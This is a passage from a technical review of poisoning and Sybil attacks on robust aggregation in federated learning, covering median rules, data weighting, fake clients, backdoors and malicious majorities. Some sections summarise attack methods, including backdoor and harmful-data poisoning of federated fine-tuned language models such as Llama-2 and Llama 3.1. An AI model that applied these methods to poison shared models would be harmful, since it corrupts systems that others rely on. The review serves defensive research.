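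The geometric median behaves the same way. If one client has a weight of 0.534, moving the result a distance D away from that client's update adds 0.534D to the weighted sum of distances, while the other clients' terms fall by at most 0.466D in total. The geometric median is therefore the large client's update.

Six centres supplied the real skin-lesion data set used in Malkani's experiments. The largest holds 53.4 percent of the training images and the smallest 1.9 percent. If only the largest is malicious, 83 percent of the centres are honest, but they have only 47 percent of the weight when centres are weighted by their number of training images.

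When a large hospital attacks, the model also loses that hospital's honest data, which would lower accuracy even if the hospital had just left. Malkani separates this effect from the attack's damage by training again without the hospital. The drop in accuracy from normal training to training without the hospital is due to the lost data, and any further drop under attack is due to the attack. The table gives both drops for the largest skin-lesion centre, in percentage points of accuracy averaged over the types of lesion.

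| Rule | Data loss | Attack damage |
|---|---|---|
| Median, equal weights | 7.5 | 3.8 |
| Median, weighted by data | 11.4 | 25.1 |
| Geometric median, equal weights | 7.7 | 3.3 |
| Geometric median, weighted by data | 14.6 | 19.5 |
| Centred clipping, equal weights | 10.4 | 2.9 |
| Centred clipping, weighted by data | 15.6 | 16.1 |
| Trimmed mean, weights applied after trimming | 12.1 | 3.0 |

When clients had equal weights, most of the drop in accuracy came from lost data, so a test without this control would have made working defences look broken. When the robust step weighted clients by their amount of data, the attack itself caused most of the drop for the two medians, and accuracy under the weighted median fell to about 12 percent, close to guessing.

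Weighting clients by how much data they hold can increase the damage from an attack well before one hospital holds half the data. In the breast-cancer data, the largest region holds 28.6 percent of the training patients. When it attacked, weighting by data raised the damage from 6.9 to 14.5 points for the geometric median and from 8.7 to 14.1 points for centred clipping.

A hospital can also become dominant because another is absent. In the heart-disease data, Cleveland has 41 percent of the patients and Hungary 35 percent, so neither controls the weighted median. But Hungary has 60 percent of the remaining weight when Cleveland is absent, and Cleveland has 63 percent when Hungary is absent. A server that checks weights only when hospitals sign up would miss this.

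Other hospitals can be worse off even when every client is honest. Under the weighted median, the skin-lesion model is effectively the largest centre's own. It was 43.1 percent accurate on the second-largest centre's patients, compared with 74.3 percent under a weighted mean. The five smaller centres lost at most 0.7 points by leaving the collaboration, so they had almost no reason to join. With equal weights, the median gave the largest centre only about half of an equal share of influence, and overall accuracy was 44.3 percent, compared with 48.9 percent under the weighted median and 49.6 percent under an unweighted mean.

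In the heart-disease data, weighting the median raised average accuracy from 72.8 to 73.8 percent but lowered accuracy at the worst-served hospital from 69.8 to 58.8 percent. The small Swiss hospital had no influence. An average over all patients can easily hide such a loss, and Malkani advises checking each hospital's accuracy separately.

Malkani also recommends keeping data weights out of the robust step. The server can first filter or trim updates by counting hospitals, then weight those that remain, as in the last row of the table. Unweighted centred clipping was also a good option. Without attackers, it stayed within 0.2 points of the unweighted mean on two data sets and beat it by 2.5 points on the third.

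Weighting by data also relies on hospitals to report their sizes truthfully. The smallest skin-lesion centre has 351 training images, and the other five have 18,246 between them. If the smallest claimed to have 18,247, it could control a weighted median. In a small collaboration, a single attacker can also be enough to break the honesty assumption. If one of four hospitals is an attacker, only 75 percent are honest, which falls short of an 80 percent assumption.

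### How many attackers are realistic

Estimates of how many malicious clients a real system might face depend mostly on whether attackers must take over existing devices or can create fake ones. Shejwalkar and colleagues argue that compromised devices are rare. Experiments commonly assume that 20 to 50 percent of clients are malicious, but Google's keyboard app has about a billion installations, so attackers would have to compromise 250 million phones to reach even 25 percent.

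An attacker would have to buy and modify phones at about $25 each, rent access to hacked phones, or compromise a popular app. They would also have to avoid security software and keep up with changes to the training code. Shejwalkar and colleagues argue that the same skills would earn more from bank fraud or ransomware. They put the realistic share of compromised clients at no more than 0.01 percent for attackers who control updates and 0.1 percent for those who can only alter data. For the keyboard app, 0.01 percent is 100,000 phones, which would cost $2.5 million to buy. Buying 25 percent would cost more than $6 billion.

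At such low shares, the server rarely selects an attacker. With 50 clients per round and 0.01 percent of the population malicious, only one round in 200 includes an attacker. In the paper's tests on handwritten characters, poisoned updates from this share of clients lowered the plain mean's accuracy from 83.4 to 73.4 percent. Robust rules lost less than 1 percent in most settings, even when 1 percent of clients were malicious.

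These estimates assume that the provider has already dealt with Sybil attacks, in which one party joins under many fake identities. According to the paper, if someone can run millions of fake accounts, the provider should fix its device checks before using federated learning.

Cao and Gong (2022), in *MPAF*, reply that fake clients cost an attacker little, because free software can imitate many Android phones on one computer. The attacker fully controls each fake client and does not have to evade an owner or security software. The attack needs no real training data, which fake clients lack. The attacker picks a model with low accuracy, for example one with random parameters. In every round, each fake client sends the difference between that model and the current global model, multiplied by a large number. All the fake clients move the global model towards the chosen one throughout training,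 so small shifts add up.

The tests had 1,000 genuine clients. Adding ten fake ones reduced the plain mean's accuracy to that of random guessing. On a data set of shopping records, 100 fake clients cut the trimmed mean's accuracy by 32 percent and 250 cut it by 49 percent, although the server knew the number of fakes and trimmed accordingly. Selecting only 1 percent of clients per round made little difference.

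Cao and Gong call the last case 25 percent fake because they divide by the number of genuine clients. Of all 1,250 accounts, 250 were fake, so 80 percent were honest. *XFED* (2026) also says that attackers typically need around 20 percent of clients to attack a real system successfully. It gives this as a reason that large coordinated attacks on genuine clients are impractical, but accepts that emulators make fake clients cheap to create where the system does not verify clients.

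The two sides are mostly counting different things, and both could be right. Compromised phones may be rare in a system that checks devices well, while fake accounts may be common in one that does not. The share of accounts that are fake can also understate their share of active clients, because fake clients can always be available. Suppose 1 percent of accounts are fake and always online, while each genuine phone is available 1 percent of the time. If the server picks at random from the available clients, about half of its active set will be fake.

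### What identity checks must establish

Some systems limit how many new clients can join each round, according to *On the Security and Privacy of Federated Learning* (2025). This limit slows a Sybil attack but does not stop a patient attacker. An identity check supports an honest-majority assumption only if it ties each account to a separate real participant.

*Trustworthy Blockchain-based Federated Learning for Electronic Health Records* (Tertulino, Almeida and Alencar, 2026) tests such a check for hospitals. A licensing board or health ministry verifies each hospital's documents and signs a digital credential for it. In every round, the hospital uses its own address to register a digital fingerprint of its update on a shared ledger. The server uses only updates that match a fingerprint from a hospital with a valid credential. The system rejects forged, expired and revoked credentials,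 including old ones that someone resubmits.

The tests split real hospital records among ten simulated hospitals and trained a model to predict deaths in hospital. The score is the probability that the model ranks a patient who died above one who survived, so random guessing scores 0.5. With five fake hospitals sending identical random updates, the coordinate-wise median scored 0.892. With ten, it fell to 0.500, as its breakdown point implies. The median with the identity check scored 0.893 with five, ten or 15 fakes, because none of their updates reached the server's aggregation rule.

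That protection is proved only for an honest issuer whose signing key has not been stolen, so faking an identity becomes as hard as deceiving or corrupting the issuer. This may be difficult when the clients are hospitals, which public authorities already license. For phones, checking that each device is genuine hardware would raise the cost of a fake client from almost nothing to roughly $25, the price of a phone.

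A credential does not show that its holder is honest. When the two largest of ten hospitals trained on reversed labels, the identity check followed by a plain weighted average scored 0.81, 0.22 and 0.20 in three runs. Replacing the average with the median raised the mean score to 0.893, because the dishonest hospitals were a minority. Tertulino and colleagues therefore recommend using the identity check to fix the number of participants and the median to limit the harm from dishonest ones.

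Their credential contains only the hospital's address and two dates. It would not stop a hospital from overstating how many patients it has, so a server that weights hospitals by the amount of data they hold would need the issuer, or someone else, to verify that number too. The credential also does not show that hospitals are under separate control. If one company runs the computers of six hospitals out of ten, an attacker who breaks into that company controls a majority, even though every credential is genuine.

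## What a malicious minority can still do

If identity checks work and most clients in every round are honest, a median stops attackers from pushing the result arbitrarily far, but they can still influence it. The server cannot distinguish a poisoned update that falls among the honest ones from an honest update based on unusual data.

### Staying inside the cut-off

In the running example, eight honest clients send values from 0.8 to 1.2, with an average of 1.0, and the server averages every value within 0.5 of the median. Two attackers who send −9 have no effect on the result. If they both send 0.5 instead, the median is still 0.95, so the filter accepts values from 0.45 to 1.45, including theirs, and the average falls to 0.90.

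If the clients at 0.8 and 1.2 also turn malicious, the six remaining honest clients still average 1.0, the median is 0.9, and the lowest value that passes is 0.4. Four attackers who send 0.4 pull the average down to 0.76.

The median alone would have been closer to 1.0 in both cases, at 0.95 and 0.9. Averaging adds precision when the filter has removed the attackers, but it gives full weight to any attacker who passes the filter. A tighter cut-off helps only a little. With a cut-off of 0.2, the filter drops the honest client at 1.2, and two attackers at 0.75 still pull the average down to 0.92.

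A plain median depends only on how many values lie on each side of it, so attackers can shift it as far with values close to the honest mean as with extreme ones. Suppose the honest values for one parameter follow a normal distribution, and 20 percent of all clients are attackers who send low values. The median then moves to the point with 37.5 percent of the honest values below it, which is 0.32 standard deviations below the honest mean. Attackers can cause this full shift by sending a value half a standard deviation below the mean, and 31 percent of honest clients send something lower. If 40 percent of clients are attackers, the median moves by 0.97 standard deviations, and a value one standard deviation below the mean is enough to cause the shift.

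Such a shift is small for one parameter, but attackers can cause it in every parameter at once. With 20 percent attackers, the total error of the coordinate-wise median is about 0.32 times the typical distance between an honest update and the honest centroid. If clients' data differ so much that this distance is five times the length of the honest centroid, the error is 1.6 times as long as the centroid and can reverse the update's direction. Zhang and colleagues describe a 2020 attack based on this weakness. Most robust rules limit the distance between their output and the honest centroid, but do not ensure that the two point in the same direction.

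*Hammer and Anvil* (Fenaux, Wang and colleagues, 2025) argues that no outlier filter or robust average can by itself stop every attack by a malicious minority. The server must accept some updates for the model to learn, so it will also accept a poisoned update that is close enough to them.

### Small shifts over many rounds

The effect of a small shift depends on whether honest updates counteract it. Suppose two of ten clients are attackers whose updates are always 0.5 below the honest average, which lowers the result by 0.1 in every round. Early in training, when the honest average is 1.0, they slow the model by a tenth. The honest average shrinks as the parameter approaches its best value, and when it reaches 0.1, the attackers' shift cancels it. If each honest step covers a tenth of the remaining distance, the parameter stops 1.0 short of its best value, however long training continues.

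The outcome is worse for a parameter that honest clients have no reason to change. Their updates to it average zero, so they don't counteract the attackers, and a shift of 0.1 per round adds up to 10 after 100 rounds.

### Median rules in recent benchmarks

The earliest attacks sent random noise or reversed gradients. Between 2019 and 2022, researchers published attacks that stay within the normal variation among honest updates, target a particular aggregation rule or copy an honest client. Some of the newest tests assume an attacker who reads every honest update and knows the server's rule.

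Hiding also limits the damage an attacker can do. Zhang and colleagues ran eight update-poisoning attacks on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, with four attackers among 20 clients. Across all the rules and settings they tested, accuracy averaged 71.2 percent without an attack, 70.1 percent under a small-perturbation attack from 2019, and 50.3 percent under random noise.

The next table gives their results for individual rules when each client sent one gradient per round, as percentages averaged over the attacks of each kind. The data-poisoning attacks were mostly backdoors, and the last column shows how often they produced the answer the attacker wanted. DnC and FLAME are newer filters. DnC drops the updates that lie furthest along the direction in which updates vary most. FLAME groups updates by direction, shortens long ones and adds noise.

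| Rule | Accuracy, update poisoning, even data | Accuracy, update poisoning, uneven data | Accuracy, data poisoning, uneven data | Attack success, data poisoning, uneven data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 57.4 | 51.1 | 55.0 | 62.0 |
| Trimmed mean | 62.6 | 56.1 | 61.1 | 52.6 |
| Coordinate-wise median | 71.4 | 61.0 | 69.5 | 54.0 |
| Geometric median | 66.7 | 63.4 | 75.8 | 38.9 |
| Multi-Krum | 67.1 | 46.0 | 52.0 | 8.8 |
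| DnC | 75.2 | 52.3 | 52.0 | 26.4 |
| FLAME | 74.6 | 51.7 | 51.6 | 17.7 |

On uneven data, the two medians preserved accuracy best but failed to stop many targeted attacks. Multi-Krum and FLAME blocked most of those attacks but greatly reduced accuracy. Some rules needed a lower learning rate on uneven data, so small differences between rows mean little.

*SpectralKrum* tested an adaptive attack on CIFAR-10 data divided very unevenly among clients, with two attackers and ten clients per round. The attackers imitated the pattern of past honest updates to pass filters that look for departures from it. But the attack harmed the medians more than it harmed most of those filters. Accuracy averaged over training fell from 57.8 to 39.6 percent for the geometric median, from 48.0 to 35.7 percent for the coordinate-wise median and from 55.2 to 45.2 percent for the trimmed mean. Multi-Krum lost less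 than a point. The paper's own rule scored five points higher under attack than without one, so gaps of that size may be noise.

In a small group of clients, even two attackers can cause large errors. In *Robust and Personalized Federated Learning for Aircraft-Engine Prognostics*, two coordinated attackers among six clients raised the coordinate-wise median's prediction error to 37.3, although one third is well below its breakdown point. For comparison, its error was 16.5 when a single attacker planted a backdoor, which is meant to leave ordinary predictions intact. The trimmed mean's error reached 84.0 with two attackers. With six clients, trimming two values from each end gives the median, so the trimmed mean must have trimmed fewer and could not remove both attackers.

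### Why backdoors fit this gap

Much of a backdoor attacker's update can agree with the honest ones, because the attacker wants ordinary accuracy to stay high. The rest trains the model to give the attacker's chosen answer when the trigger appears. Honest clients have no examples containing the trigger, so they do little to undo this training. Small shifts therefore accumulate, as they did for the parameter with an honest average of zero. At least one attack published before 2025 deliberately uses parameters that honest clients rarely change.

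*INDEXGUARD* (Dogani, İşler and Laoutaris, 2026) measured how quickly a backdoor spreads under plain averaging. Ten clients fine-tuned a language model by training small add-on modules. Two of them inserted a trigger sentence into 5 percent of their own examples, or 1 percent of all examples if clients hold equal amounts. Within 30 rounds, the trigger worked almost every time, both in Llama-2-7B, which sorted news articles by topic, and in a smaller model that classified film reviews. Accuracy on ordinary text held up, so a standard accuracy check would have missed the attack.

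In another of their tests, three of the ten clients were malicious and poisoned 10 percent of their examples. Trigger success rose from 17 percent after one round to 83 percent after five and nearly 99 percent after nine. When the three attackers each used a different kind of trigger, average success was only 33 percent after ten rounds, because their updates no longer reinforced one another. The server had no defence in these experiments, so the first one shows what a 20 percent minority can do to an undefended server and is not evidence that the median fails.

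*BackFed* (Dao, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) tested backdoor attacks against median rules. Attackers held 10 of 100 clients, and the server picked ten clients at random in each of 300 rounds. At that share, attackers make up half or more of the clients in a round only about once in 1,500 rounds, so the medians were almost always within their breakdown points.

The table shows the trigger's success rate on CIFAR-10, in percent. In the first two columns, attackers poisoned their data whenever the server picked them, and the figures cover the last 30 rounds of the attack. In the last column, they sent greatly enlarged updates in a single round.

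| Rule | Repeated attack, fixed trigger | Repeated attack, optimised trigger | Single enlarged attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 58.2 | 96.9 | 99.4 |
| Coordinate-wise median | 59.5 | 98.9 | 49.8 |
| Geometric median | 81.0 | 99.4 | 23.3 |
| Trimmed mean | 82.6 | 100.0 | 0.8 |
| Krum | 5.1 | 31.9 | 75.8 |

The trimmed mean almost completely blocked the enlarged updates but missed the quiet, repeated ones. Krum did the opposite. Dao and colleagues explain that the enlarged updates were far from the honest ones but close to each other, and that Krum favours updates that lie close together. Another kind of optimised trigger worked every time against all five rules.

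These figures do not prove that a median is worse than no defence, because the server's step size may have differed between rules, and a smaller step slows a backdoor. A median can help against some backdoors, but an honest majority does not ensure that it will. On handwritten characters from 3,550 writers, the coordinate-wise median cut the fixed trigger's success from 65 to 26 percent, but under the geometric median the trigger worked 99 percent of the time. In the aircraft-engine study, with one attacker among six clients, the coordinate-wise median cut backdoor success from 45.8 to 11.6 percent.

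An attacker who knows all the honest updates and the server's rule needs to control very few clients. Fenaux and colleagues tested such attackers on CIFAR-10 with 20 clients. They did not test the plain coordinate-wise median, but they tested a version that first averages clients' updates in random groups. This version stopped one attacker, but with two, the backdoor worked 99.8 percent of the time and ordinary accuracy was still 83.5 percent. One attacker defeated Krum, and four defeated the most resistant existing defence in the study, a filter that combines three measures of distance. Few real attackers would know this much, so these results describe the worst case.

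The closest language-model result with a median-type rule concerns openly harmful training data instead of a hidden trigger. In *Safe-FedLLM*, Tao, Tian and colleagues (2026) trained Llama 3.1 8B across ten clients. When all the clients were honest, an automatic check rated 90.8 percent of the model's replies to harmful requests as safe. When three of the clients trained on harmful answers, that share fell to 51.7 percent under plain averaging, 51.5 percent under the trimmed mean and 60.2 percent under Multi-Krum.

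The model's score for ordinary helpfulness did not fall, so monitoring it would not have revealed the attack. The server picked only three clients per round, which gives attackers a majority in 18 percent of rounds. Some of the damage may therefore have come from those rounds, when no majority-based rule could have worked.

### Honest clients who look like attackers

A server can catch more of these attacks with a stricter filter, but this also removes more honest clients. For example, a clinic that treats a rare disease sends an update that is both valuable and unusual enough to look suspicious, because the model has not yet learned about that disease.

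Filters can be worse than chance at telling malicious updates from honest ones. Dao and colleagues found that under the fixed-trigger attack, only 4 percent of the updates FLAME rejected were malicious, and it caught only 12 percent of the malicious updates. If it had rejected updates at random in the same rounds, about 15 percent of those rejected would have been malicious. The poisoned updates evidently looked more ordinary than many honest ones. For Multi-Krum, 83 percent of the rejected updates were malicious, but it was given the exact number of malicious updates in each round.

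Robust rules can lose useful information even when nobody attacks. *SpectralKrum* divided the photographs so unevenly that some clients held only a few of the ten classes. Without an attack, accuracy averaged over training was 57.8 percent for the geometric median, 48.0 for the coordinate-wise median, 39.0 for Bulyan and 26.8 for Krum. Krum uses a single client's update in each round. This evidence is indirect, because relying on fewer updates also adds noise and the paper does not report accuracy for each client. Malkani's hospital experiments provide more direct evidence, since they measured how much influence atypical sites lost.

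The benchmark by Zhang and colleagues found a similar pattern. Under data poisoning, Multi-Krum's accuracy fell from 73.7 to 52.0 percent and FLAME's from 74.6 to 51.6 percent when the data was spread unevenly across clients instead of evenly. The geometric median's accuracy stayed at about 75 percent. Multi-Krum and FLAME, which rejected backdoors most effectively, were therefore among the rules that lost the most accuracy when honest clients' data differed.

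Attackers can exploit this by copying an ordinary honest client, so that clients with different data count for less. In the earlier example with 50 honest clients at −1 and 50 at +1, a single attacker who copied the second group moved the median to +1, so the first group lost all its influence. A filter that uses only the updates cannot separate the copies from the originals.

### When a weighted mean does better

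If attackers can only mislabel their data, their updates stay limited in size, and an aggregation rule that follows the majority may do more harm than the attackers would. If a fraction δ of clients is poisoned and every poisoned update is within a distance A of the honest centroid, the mean of all the updates is within δA of that centroid. With 10 percent of clients poisoned, the error is at most a tenth of A. The error has no such limit if poisoned clients can send any vector.

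A simple example shows why strong heterogeneity favours the mean. Suppose each of ten clients has examples of just one digit, different for each client, and its update raises that digit's own parameter by 1. One client has wrong labels and raises another digit's parameter instead. As in the earlier example with three clients, the coordinate-wise median is zero in every coordinate. It is 0.33 from the honest centroid, compared with 0.09 for the mean.

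In *Topology-Independent Robustness of the Weighted Mean under Label Poisoning Attacks*, Peng, Li and colleagues (2026) ran a similar test in peer-to-peer networks. Ten participants each held one class of handwritten digits, and one of them trained on reversed labels. The weighted mean worked well in both networks they tried, and in one it outperformed five robust rules, including the trimmed mean and centred clipping.

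Their analysis assumes label poisoning and strong heterogeneity. The heterogeneity matters because A is then about as large as the differences among honest participants, so the poisoned updates are no more extreme than many honest ones. Under these assumptions, the weighted mean can do better in any of three situations:

- The poisoned share of the whole network is smaller than the largest poisoned share among any honest participant's neighbours.
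- Removing the poisoned participants would split the honest ones into separate groups.
- The honest participants have few links to each other, and at least one has a high share of poisoned neighbours.

The first condition matters because a robust rule needs enough honest participants in every neighbourhood, while the weighted mean's error depends on the poisoned share of the whole network. Peng and colleagues choose the weights so that each participant has equal influence on the network-wide average.

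These network conditions do not arise with a central server, because all the participating clients are its neighbours. The argument for using the mean then depends on attackers poisoning labels and on clients' data differing strongly, as the 2024 paper on the mean aggregator already argued.

Results from broader attacks are mixed. Zhang and colleagues used handwritten digits divided unevenly among clients and averaged accuracy over seven data-poisoning attacks, some of which also enlarged the updates. The plain mean reached 94.7 percent and the coordinate-wise median 74.9 percent when clients sent one gradient per round. The median did better when clients trained for longer before sending an update, reaching 92.1 percent compared with 83.6 percent for the mean.

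Even where the mean was more accurate, targeted attacks succeeded more often under it than under the median (62.5 versus 39.3 percent). The mean is therefore reasonable when clients' data differ greatly, attackers cannot change the training code, and a backdoor would do little harm.

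## What happens when malicious clients become the majority

Once coordinated attackers outnumber the honest clients, they control the median, and a median-centroid defence removes the honest updates as outliers.

### From four attackers to six

In the running example, where every attacker sends −9, the median moves to −9 once attackers control six of the ten clients. The four remaining honest clients send 0.8, 0.9, 0.9 and 1.0, but the filter drops all four values and outputs −9. The plain mean is −5.04 because the honest values still have 40% of the weight.

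| Attackers | Honest centroid | Mean | Average of updates within 0.5 of the median |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.95 | −3.03 | 0.95 |
| 5 | 0.92 | −4.04 | no update passes |
| 6 | 0.90 | −5.04 | −9.00 |

The mean falls by about 1 with each extra attacker. The filter's output exactly matches the correct value with four attackers and the attackers' value with six.

The mean is an unsafe fallback because attackers who know that the server averages can send larger values. If something limits the size of their updates, the mean does less harm than the filter. Suppose the six attackers reverse a typical honest update and send −0.9. The mean is then −0.18 and the filter outputs −0.9, so the filter moves the model five times as far in the wrong direction as the mean does. If the attackers send −0.5, the mean is 0.06, a small step in the right direction, but the filter outputs −0.5.

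### The PoCQ stress test

In *PoCQ*, Abed, Mahmood and Chowdhury (2026) measured where this reversal begins in a system with no central server. In every round, a committee of peers, normally four to six, votes on each node's update. Each member compares the update with the median of the other updates it holds, including its own. It votes to reject if the update points away from the median direction (a cosine below −0.1). It also rejects if, in at least two of the model's four layers, the size of the change is more than 2.5 times the median size or less than a tenth of it.

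Abed and colleagues tested PoCQ with 20 nodes training a model to classify images of colon tissue into nine types. They raised the number of attackers from 4 to 11 and tried two committee sizes. When eight attackers flipped the signs of their updates, accuracy was 77.6 percent, about the same as without an attack. With ten, it fell to 13.2 percent, close to random guessing. The share of honest updates that PoCQ kept out of the model, by rejecting them or suspending their senders, rose from 11 to 96 percent.

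When the attackers instead added independent Gaussian noise to their updates, the defence worked throughout. It rejected almost every poisoned update and fewer than one in a hundred honest updates, and accuracy fell only from 77.2 to 73.1 percent, even with a majority of attackers (11 of 20 nodes).

Larger committees did not prevent the collapse under sign flipping. Abed and colleagues explain that a larger committee only reflects the attackers' share of the network more accurately. A rough calculation supports this. Suppose an honest node judges another honest node's update against its own update and those of four random peers. At least three of these five updates are malicious 21 percent of the time with eight attackers in the network, and 38 percent of the time with ten. With 11 updates instead of five, the chance of a malicious majority falls to 16 percent with eight attackers but rises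 to 52 percent with ten, because attackers then make up ten of the 18 nodes from which the peers are drawn.

Two older systems collapsed at the same point, to 18.6 and 4.7 percent accuracy. Abed and colleagues attribute the limit to median-based validation, but that cannot fully explain it, because validators in those systems vote on measured accuracy and do not use a median. They still rely on the other participants' votes.

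### Why coordination matters as well as number

Sign-flipping attackers can form a rival majority because they all push the model in roughly the same direction, whereas attackers who add independent noise share no direction. PoCQ can still detect the noisy attackers one by one because noise makes their updates unusually long. It also excludes nodes rejected in one round from the next round's comparisons. Its length test is stricter on long updates than on short ones, so even if noisy updates set the median length, an honest update would pass unless it was less than a tenth as long.

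The coordinate-wise median also works better when attackers don't coordinate. Suppose five honest clients send values near zero for some parameter, and five attackers each send a large value that is equally likely to be positive or negative. The median falls outside the range of honest values only if all five attackers choose the same sign, which happens for one parameter in 16 on average. If the attackers agree on the sign beforehand, the median falls outside that range for every parameter.

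d'Orsi, Novikov and Steurer (2020) prove a more general version of this result in *Consistent regression when oblivious outliers overwhelm*, for errors that do not depend on the data. Applied to a single parameter, one of their theorems implies that a median-like estimate has a squared error of at most a constant times 1/(α²n) if the errors of the n clients are independent and symmetric around zero, and each is no larger than 1 with probability at least α. The share α can be far below one half, but reaching the same bound at α = 0.1 takes 100 times as many clients as at α = 1. They note that when an adversary chooses the errors after seeing the data, a unique estimate is possible only if fewer than half of the values are corrupted.

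For whole vectors, the number of clients needed is impractically large. *Entangled Mean Estimation in High-Dimensions* (Diakonikolas, Kane and colleagues, 2025) gives a near-optimal method for independent normal noise around a common mean when only a share α of the samples is reasonably precise. The method needs more than D/α samples, where D is the number of parameters. With 1,663,370 parameters and α = 0.1, that is over 16 million clients.

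Attackers can be coordinated in this sense without communicating. In *Robust Federated Learning under Adversarial Attacks via Loss-Based Client Clustering* (2025), Kritharakis, Jakovetic and colleagues made five of ten clients malicious from round 15 of 50. Each attacker used only its own data and update. The table shows percentage accuracy on CIFAR-10 after the attack began.

| Rule | No attack | Reversed labels | Sign flipping | Noise with a mean of 0.25 |
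|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 67.3 | 31.8 | 1.9 | 12.2 |
| Coordinate-wise median | 66.4 | 33.2 | 2.3 | 14.2 |
| Krum | 60.3 | 60.2 | 59.2 | 59.0 |

When exactly half the clients were malicious, the median protected the model hardly better than averaging did. The noise did serious damage here, unlike in the PoCQ test, partly because its mean was above zero, so every attacker tended to push each parameter upwards. The noise was also much stronger, with a standard deviation of 1 compared with 0.004 in PoCQ's main tests, so the shared direction may not be the main cause of the damage.

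Krum's success doesn't contradict the one-half limit, because that limit assumes attackers who can cluster as tightly as honest clients. According to Kritharakis and colleagues, Krum worked in these tests because the honest updates were closer together than the malicious ones. On handwritten digits, clients with reversed labels formed the tighter group, and Krum's accuracy fell from 97.6 to 48.7 percent. An attacker could cause this deliberately by sending five identical updates, since Krum would give each a score of zero and select one of them.

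When attackers are a large majority, they can also interfere with one another. In *FedGuard*, Jiang, Shen and colleagues (2025) made 27 of 30 clients malicious and divided seven kinds of attack among them. With evenly distributed data, the plain coordinate-wise median still reached 75.7 percent accuracy on handwritten digits and 63.4 percent on pictures of clothing, compared with 98.6 and 90.0 percent for averaging without attackers. Some of the attacks were mild, such as halving the model's parameters or adding a little noise, which presumably helped the median.

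This partial protection is unreliable. On traffic signs, the median's accuracy was 0.4 percent, below the 2.3 percent expected from guessing among 43 classes. In another test with very uneven data, seven of eight clients each used a different attack, and the median's accuracy on handwritten digits was 9.5 percent, about the same as guessing.

### Mislabelled data from 20 to 80 percent

Xiong, Dong and colleagues (2025) varied the malicious share more widely in *FedLAD*, from 20 to 80 percent of ten nodes. The nodes trained on one of three data sets: CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 (photographs in 100 classes) or AG_NEWS (news articles in four topics). Malicious nodes swapped two labels in their own data, and the attack succeeded when the model learned the swap. The researchers compared the coordinate-wise median, the trimmed mean, Krum, two filters that look for nodes unlike the rest, and their own method,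 FedLAD, which keeps only updates that it cannot build from the others.

The attack success rate against all five existing methods rose sharply on every data set once more than half the nodes were malicious. The rate against FedLAD rose at the same point on CIFAR-10 and AG_NEWS, but on CIFAR-100 it rose only when more than 70 percent of nodes were malicious. These results do not support the claim in the paper's abstract that the attack success rate is low when 20 to 80 percent of nodes are malicious. Krum resisted the attack better than the other existing methods but had the lowest accuracy.

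The sweep is good evidence that these rules stop working when about half the nodes are malicious, but the rules may not be the only cause. If nodes hold similar amounts of data and more than half of them swap two labels, most examples of those two classes are mislabelled, so even a model trained on all the data in one place would probably learn the swap. Sign flipping gives cleaner evidence about the aggregation rule because it corrupts the updates but leaves the data correct.

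### How reputation makes the reversal last

A plain median uses only the current round's updates, so it recovers as soon as honest clients regain the majority. A defence that keeps a reputation score for each client may not recover, because honest clients lose reputation each time the filter rejects them.

This can happen quickly under PoCQ's rules. Each node starts with a reputation of 0.5. After five warm-up rounds, PoCQ multiplies the reputation by 0.9 in every round, then adds 0.1 if the committee accepted the node's update or subtracts 0.1 if it rejected it. PoCQ suspends any node whose reputation is below 0.1. Three rejections in a row take an honest node from 0.5 to 0.35, 0.215 and then 0.094, so PoCQ suspends it. An attacker whose updates the committee accepts in the same three rounds rises from 0.5 to 0.64.

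A suspended node can neither submit updates nor vote. The first suspension lasts five rounds, and each later one lasts twice as long as the one before. An honest node that committees always reject therefore takes part in only 15 of 50 rounds. While it is suspended, attackers make up a larger share of the remaining nodes. It returns with a reputation of 0.5. After the first suspension, an attacker that has passed every round has a reputation of 0.78, so its vote counts for more, because PoCQ weights votes by reputation.

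This feedback may partly explain why PoCQ failed completely with ten attackers. With ten nodes on each side, neither group starts with an advantage, so a few chance rejections after the warm-up could have put the attackers ahead, and the reputation rules would then have widened their lead.

Excluding nodes can also bring a network closer to a malicious majority. In another PoCQ test, six of the 20 nodes voted against every update they judged, and four others sent poisoned updates designed to look ordinary. PoCQ removed the six dishonest voters, but it also suspended four honest nodes. The four remaining attackers then made up 40 percent of the active nodes, up from 20 percent, and accuracy fell to 67.7 percent, compared with 77.6 percent without an attack.

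There is evidence of the same feedback outside federated learning, in networks where vehicles warn one another of road hazards. *From Trust Scores to Driver Decisions* (Abasıkeleş-Turgut, 2026) builds on a system in which vehicles rate each other and a central authority lowers the credibility of any vehicle whose ratings differ from the median. If colluding vehicles supply most of the ratings of some vehicle, the honest raters appear wrong and lose credibility. This can happen even when attackers are a minority overall, because only some vehicles rate any given one.

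One older system filters out outlying ratings and averages the rest. In simulations where attackers continuously sent false reports and false ratings, it banned 95 percent of honest vehicles when attackers made up a quarter of all vehicles, and every honest vehicle when they made up 40 percent. These figures may overstate the system's weakness, because Abasıkeleş-Turgut reimplemented it and could not reproduce the low trust in attackers that its original paper reported.

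Permanent bans, which adaptive federated averaging imposes on clients with a poor record, are riskier still. If attackers held a majority long enough to get honest clients banned, those clients would stay out even after the attackers left.

### What an operator could observe

The number of rejected updates can stay the same when attackers become the majority. In the running example, the filter rejects four of the ten clients whether there are four attackers or six, but with six attackers, the rejected clients are the honest ones. If the takeover happens during training, a log of rejections by client would show the server suddenly rejecting clients it had always accepted. There is no such change if attackers have the majority from the first round.

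Another warning sign is that updates stay split into two clusters for many rounds. In the running example, one cluster is near 0.9 and the other is at −9. But honest clients can also form two clusters, for instance if half the hospitals use a different scanner, so the pattern is a reason to investigate but doesn't prove an attack.

Accuracy on examples that the server keeps out of training is more informative. In the experiments by Kritharakis and colleagues on handwritten digits, accuracy under the median fell sharply when the attack began and had not recovered when training ended 35 rounds later. A score well below random guessing is especially suspicious. A ten-class model that has learned nothing scores about 10 percent, so the 2.3 percent under sign flipping suggests that training was pushing the model away from correct answers.

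A targeted attack can still have little effect on overall accuracy. Swapping two labels affects half the classes in AG_NEWS but only 2 percent of those in CIFAR-100, where a complete swap would lower overall accuracy by at most two points on a balanced test set. Per-class accuracy would reveal the swap, but not a backdoor whose trigger is missing from the test examples. Accuracy may also give little advance warning. In the PoCQ test, it was still normal with eight attackers, when the system was already excluding 11 percent of honest updates.

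The held-out examples must come from a trusted source. If the server instead took the median of the accuracies that clients reported on their own data, a malicious majority would control that median too.

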